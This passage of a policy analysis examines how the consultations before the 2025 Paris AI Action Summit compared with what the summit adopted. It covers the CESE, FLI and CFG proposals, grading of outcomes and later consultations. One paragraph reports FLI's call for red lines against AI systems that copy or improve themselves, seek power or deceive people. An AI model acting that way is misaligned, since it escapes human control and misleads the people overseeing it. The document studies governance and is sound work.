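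The label is more demanding than a leaderboard would be because providers must justify using AI at all, whereas a leaderboard can reward efficiency in a product nobody needs. According to the CESE, both also face the obstacle that large AI producers disclose so little about their models and infrastructure that users struggle to measure the environmental impact. A GreenAI Leaderboard would have needed those companies' cooperation from the start.

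The CESE's position on public services is closer to the Make.org voters' views than any documented deliverable in the joint report. The CESE wants public services always to offer human contact and assistance, so that people can refuse AI and still receive what they are entitled to. In support, CESE (2025) reports that 32% of the French population, or 16 million people, consider themselves unable to benefit fully from digital technology.

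The opinion prints short recommendations from citizens alongside the numbered ones, which are more specific. On the environment, citizens ask for transparency, responsible energy use and sustainable infrastructure, while the numbered recommendations specify what a data-centre study should contain. Several months of hearings evidently did not remove this gap between citizens' aims and specialists' drafting, which also appears throughout the joint report.

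A summit could not grant most of the CESE's demands, which were addressed to the French government, the EU, employers and unions. The opinion was more useful as a programme for action within France.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, wrote directly to Macron and Bouverot. Its *FLI AI Action Summit Recommendations* (2024) appeared on 26 November, the same day as France's shortlist, and the final version followed on 6 February, four days before the summit. In the final version, the institute asked for a session on the danger of losing control of autonomous AI. It also asked governments to set "red lines" around five risks: systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

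The joint report's documented items are milder. Thresholds and audits could lead to red lines, but neither summary mentions red lines, and the five priorities give as much space to the environment and education as to safety. Still, both sets of advice supported independent checks. Bello, who led the institute's work on the summit, urged France to persuade leading companies to accept third-party verification "in line with the outcome of the Expert Consultation". Campaigners could already use the joint report to cite 200 experts in support of a demand they would have made anyway.

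CFG's proposals were narrower. It asked countries to agree on interim risk thresholds and refine them later, arguing that imperfect limits were safer than none while the science matured. It suggested starting with thresholds for the computing power used to train a model and for capabilities such as helping with biological synthesis or rewriting its own code. It also wanted shared definitions of basic terms and a commitment from each country to create an AI regulator by the end of 2025. The joint report's summary calls for "clear thresholds" without this detail.

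The CESE and the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) held the last of these exercises, a public morning in the CESE's chamber, on Friday 7 February, three days before the summit began. Speakers contributed from the floor, on an equal footing with the audience, in two debates, one on AI in public services and one on AI at work. Translators and representatives of tax officials described systems that managers had introduced without consulting staff. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, opened the meeting and said she wanted to make the summit as inclusive as possible. The CNNum's record of her speech includes no explanation of how anything she heard that morning would reach the negotiators.

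## What the summit adopted, and what the consultations changed

The summit ended on 11 February 2025 with a short text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions of national security. The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Those themes also run through the joint report, so the parts of the statement closest to the consultations may have contributed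 to the American refusal to sign.

### Recommendations and outcomes

The statement contains three fairly concrete measures. A group of "founding members" launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, involving the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The summit also had results outside the statement. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists a sustainability coalition of 91 partners and the first International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts. Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (*10 AI Governance Priorities*, 2025) also credit the summit with launching the AI Energy Score leaderboard, which ranks AI models by energy use. The table compares these results with recommendations from the joint report.

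| Recommendation | Nearest result in Paris | In the summit statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interest AI, including an AI Commons | Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million | Yes, as a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" |
| International task force on labour market disruption | Network of work observatories | Yes |
| GreenAI Leaderboard | AI Energy Score leaderboard | No, though the text welcomes the energy observatory |
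| International scientific cooperation on AI risks | International AI Safety Report | No, though signatories back a planned UN scientific panel |
| Thresholds for oversight | A discussion among experts | No |
| Report card on companies' commitments | None | No, though signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| Global education and critical thinking initiative | None | No, education is only a subject for the work observatories |
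| Lasting role for civil society in governance | None agreed by governments | Only a recognised "need" for multistakeholder dialogue |

Even where there was a result, it was usually weaker than the recommendation. An observatory measures what happens to jobs, whereas a task force could have prepared for the losses. Current AI will fund open datasets, smaller models and work on accountability, but the AI Commons was supposed to give citizens a say in how developers design AI. (The press kit does mention citizen participation among the new platform's fields, so the foundation could still move in that direction.)

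The summit team had planned something close to the report card. In its press kit, the AI Action Summit promised an opportunity to "take stock" of the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI companies. According to CSIS, many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had produced them by the time of the summit, but none presented its framework in Paris, and they showed new products instead.

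The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together at the summit to discuss risk thresholds, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The signatories did not agree on any thresholds.

The statement matches the joint report better than it matches the public vote. The most popular idea on Make.org was to monitor AI's expansion and define its role, and another large one was to limit AI to specific uses and sectors. The statement sets no such limits, and one of its six priorities is "making innovation in AI thrive". Current AI, the largest new project, resembles an idea that divided voters, "Address public interest issues through AI". Make.org's citizen report classes this idea as controversial and summarises it partly as creating tools and sharing them globally, which is close to what the foundation intends to do. On the results page, 47% supported a proposal for public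 institutions to create AI for major social and environmental causes, and 36% opposed it. But voters supported AI for medical diagnosis, so they might have liked some of the foundation's projects more than its general purpose.

### The 55% grade

On 28 February 2025, The Future Society published *Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?*, which found that the summit had implemented 55% of the recommendations. The Future Society had led the expert consultation and helped to write the recommendations it was assessing. This could bias the assessment in either direction, because a high figure would suggest that the consultations had worked, while a low one would strengthen the case for more campaigning.

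The figure cannot be a simple count of the 15 deliverables, since eight out of 15 is 53% and nine is 60%. Half marks don't produce it either, because 8.5 out of 15 is 57%. The graders must have used finer marks, given some items more weight, or counted something other than the deliverables. For example, 11 out of 20 smaller recommendations would give the right percentage.

The 55% score also looks generous. Of the 11 deliverables that The Future Society and OpenMined describe, only four have a recognisable counterpart among the results above: the AI Commons, the labour task force, the GreenAI Leaderboard and the scientific cooperation. Even if some loose matches get full marks and the summit fully adopted the four deliverables that neither organisation describes, the total would be eight out of 15, or 53%. To reach 55%, the graders probably gave credit for discussions, side events or statements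 of principle. That may be a reasonable way to grade a summit, but it measures movement in the right direction more than implementation.

Two other quoted figures are 68% support for risk thresholds and 77% for corporate accountability. They look like Make.org results, but none of the 24 ideas in the citizen report is specifically about either subject, and the published percentages for the top four ideas run from 81% to 86%. Both figures could belong to less popular ideas, since a proposal needed only 63% to count towards one. They would then measure support for a broader idea that somebody has relabelled, such as public oversight of AI research. Without a link to particular proposals, the two figures are not evidence that the public voted for risk thresholds or corporate accountability.

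An overall percentage also hides how much each recommendation mattered to the people who had asked for it. Between 15 and 25 February, Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society asked civil society organisations to rank ten measures, and 44 replied. Jeanmaire and colleagues gave a measure ten points for each first place, nine for each second place and so on, then took the average:

| Measure | Average points |
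| --- | --- |
| Legally binding "red lines" for certain AI systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits and verification of companies' safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports on risk | 4.21 |
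| Large "AI for Good" collaborations | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

Most of what the summit delivered belongs in the bottom four rows. The sample was small, and the organisations answered just after the summit, so some may have ranked highest whatever it had left undone. Even so, the ranking suggests that they did not think they had got more than half of what they wanted.

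### Which came first

A recommendation that matches an outcome influenced it only if the outcome would otherwise have been different. Given the dates, most of the Paris results would probably have been the same without the recommendations.

Current AI came out of the public interest AI track, whose contact group had been meeting since June 2024, before the consultations opened, and France's November shortlist already included a global platform. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the safety report's panel to the earlier Bletchley Park summit. The UN scientific panel comes from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN adopted in September 2024, the same month that voting began in the consultation, where voters also wanted regular reports on AI like those on climate change.

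It is less clear whether the consultations influenced the network of work observatories. The press kit describes the network as already under way but gives no starting date. The future of work envoy could have taken something from the joint report in December, though the experts had asked for a different kind of body.

The AI Energy Score leaderboard is the summit outcome most likely to have been influenced by the consultations. It resembles the GreenAI Leaderboard in form and purpose, and France's November shortlist included a package on sustainable AI but no leaderboard. But the summit's own work on sustainability had gathered the views of more than 150 organisations in 20 countries, any of which could have suggested a ranking. If the idea came from the December presentation, there were also only nine weeks to devise a test, run it on a range of models and publish the scores. More likely,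 the project already existed and the experts knew about it when they recommended a leaderboard.

The summit's main documents do not attribute any outcome to the consultations. The statement does not mention them, and the press kit only lists them as one channel among several. On 5 February, Bouverot told deputies that the summit would announce the public interest foundation and the sustainability coalition. Her opening presentation, as recorded by the Assemblée nationale, does not mention the consultations. The nearest thing to an acknowledgement is in her foreword to the press kit, where she wrote that respondents across the world, whom she did not identify, "do not want to be passive consumers" of AI services and want a part in their design and governance.

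Rebecca Finlay made a much more specific claim of influence in *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?* (2025). Finlay heads Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies and civil society organisations, and she sat on the summit's steering committee. She wrote that her organisation's guidelines had informed the Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, a set of company commitments announced at the summit. She was particularly pleased that the pledge covered data enrichment workers, who label and prepare data for AI systems. Finlay had an interest in claiming this influence, but readers can check it by comparing the guidelines with the pledge. To check the consultations' influence, outsiders would need successive drafts of the summit's texts, to see what changed after December.

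The consultations may still have had influence that is hard to trace, because officials rarely explain where each line of a communiqué came from. An envoy who already favoured a measure, for example, may have found it easier to defend once 200 experts had recommended something similar. That would have strengthened French plans rather than changed them.

### Who shaped the final text

In her foreword, Bouverot called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness", much as The Future Society had described the consultations. Finlay largely agreed, writing that working group meetings and open calls for ideas had drawn a broad range of advice, and that the statement, while "high level", addressed most of the subjects her organisation had raised with governments. The statement includes nothing specific on citizen participation, which was one of those subjects.

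Konstantinos Komaitis came close to the opposite conclusion in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), published by a research group that studies digital policy and disinformation. He wrote that the final text was the product of "government-only input". In his account, governments had no direct exchanges with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. Civil society organisations had also found it extremely difficult to get in. (Bouverot had told deputies that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come.)

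The two accounts mostly concern different stages. Finlay describes months of preparation, while Komaitis describes the two days in Paris and the negotiation of the text. Governments often consult widely and then negotiate alone. Komaitis may slightly exaggerate their isolation, since the official programme for the second day put guests from business and civil society in the plenary session with the leaders. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also includes non-state signatories, among them Partnership on AI and Sciences Po, one of the consultations' five organisers. But organisations can sign a text they did not help write, and Finlay does not claim that outsiders drafted this one, so Komaitis is probably right about who wrote it.

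The digital rights organisation EFF complained that industry speakers notably outnumbered those from civil society and that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability. Make.org's voters had supported action on both AI's biases and its environmental impact. France did schedule a side event on the environment at the ecology ministry.

The consultation findings were also presented outside the main programme. Renaissance Numérique, The Future Society and five other organisations presented them on 11 February at an official side event on civil society's role in AI governance. Sixty-one participants then proposed ways to fill the gaps in AI governance, according to Jeanmaire and colleagues. The heads of state and government were holding their plenary session at the Grand Palais the same day, so the presentation came too late to affect the statement. CSIS wrote that the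 participants from outside industry seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". The Future of Life Institute, which had cited the expert consultation in support of its own demands, urged countries not to sign the statement.

### Later consultations

Public participation continued with a student assembly at the École normale supérieure during the summit. From June to October 2025, Make.org ran a national dialogue with a coalition of companies, experts and public institutions on how AI could improve the lives of people in France while limiting the risks. According to Make.org's report, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025), 33,922 people took part, almost three times as many as in 2024.

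However, they cast fewer votes (102,236), about three each compared with ten in 2024. There were also nearly twice as many validated proposals (953), so the average proposal received only about 107 votes, less than half the earlier number. Results for single proposals were therefore less reliable despite the larger turnout, with the minimum margin of error on a close result rising from about six percentage points to more than nine. The report does break participation down by region.

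CNNum's successor, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, held its own online consultation from 10 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, with 6,122 respondents. In *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026), the council was unusually frank about who they were. Managers and senior professionals made up 45%, manual workers 0.4% (about 24 people) and agricultural workers 0.25% (about 15). The council concluded that it could not hold future conversations only online and promised to broaden its methods. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, the French state's reform agency, analysed the open answers with a government AI assistant, and people checked the themes it found.

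This council also adopted the priorities that came out of the consultation and announced that it was using them to guide its work, which the summit had not done for its contributors. That is much easier for a council planning its own programme than for dozens of governments negotiating a text. But the summit envoys controlled the five tracks and could have published a similar reply about them.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Jeanmaire and colleagues had asked its organisers to verify whether companies had kept their earlier safety commitments and to set up transparent ways for civil society to take part. In *Reflections and Recommendations*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in the technology sector, has since called for a calendar of consultations, a public repository of written submissions, and "summaries explaining how stakeholder input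 informed final decisions and outcomes". Without such summaries, readers have to infer the Paris consultations' influence from dates and from similarities between proposals and outcomes.

Some campaigners, including the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, the group behind the plan to involve 10,000 citizens, want participation to become a permanent part of global AI governance. The coalition's founders, the French consultancy Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, want to connect citizens' deliberations with decision-makers, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* (2025). Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* sets out a related proposal that he and his colleagues prepared for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Their standing citizens' track would link local deliberation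 to global meetings. It could solve the timing problem that weakened the Paris consultations by producing results before a host had chosen its priorities, but governments would still have to agree to respond to those results.

Participants at a meeting in Geneva worked on designing such a track. They included 70 civil society representatives and 19 government representatives, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together, Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance*. Swiss foreign ministry officials also previewed their preparations for the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027.
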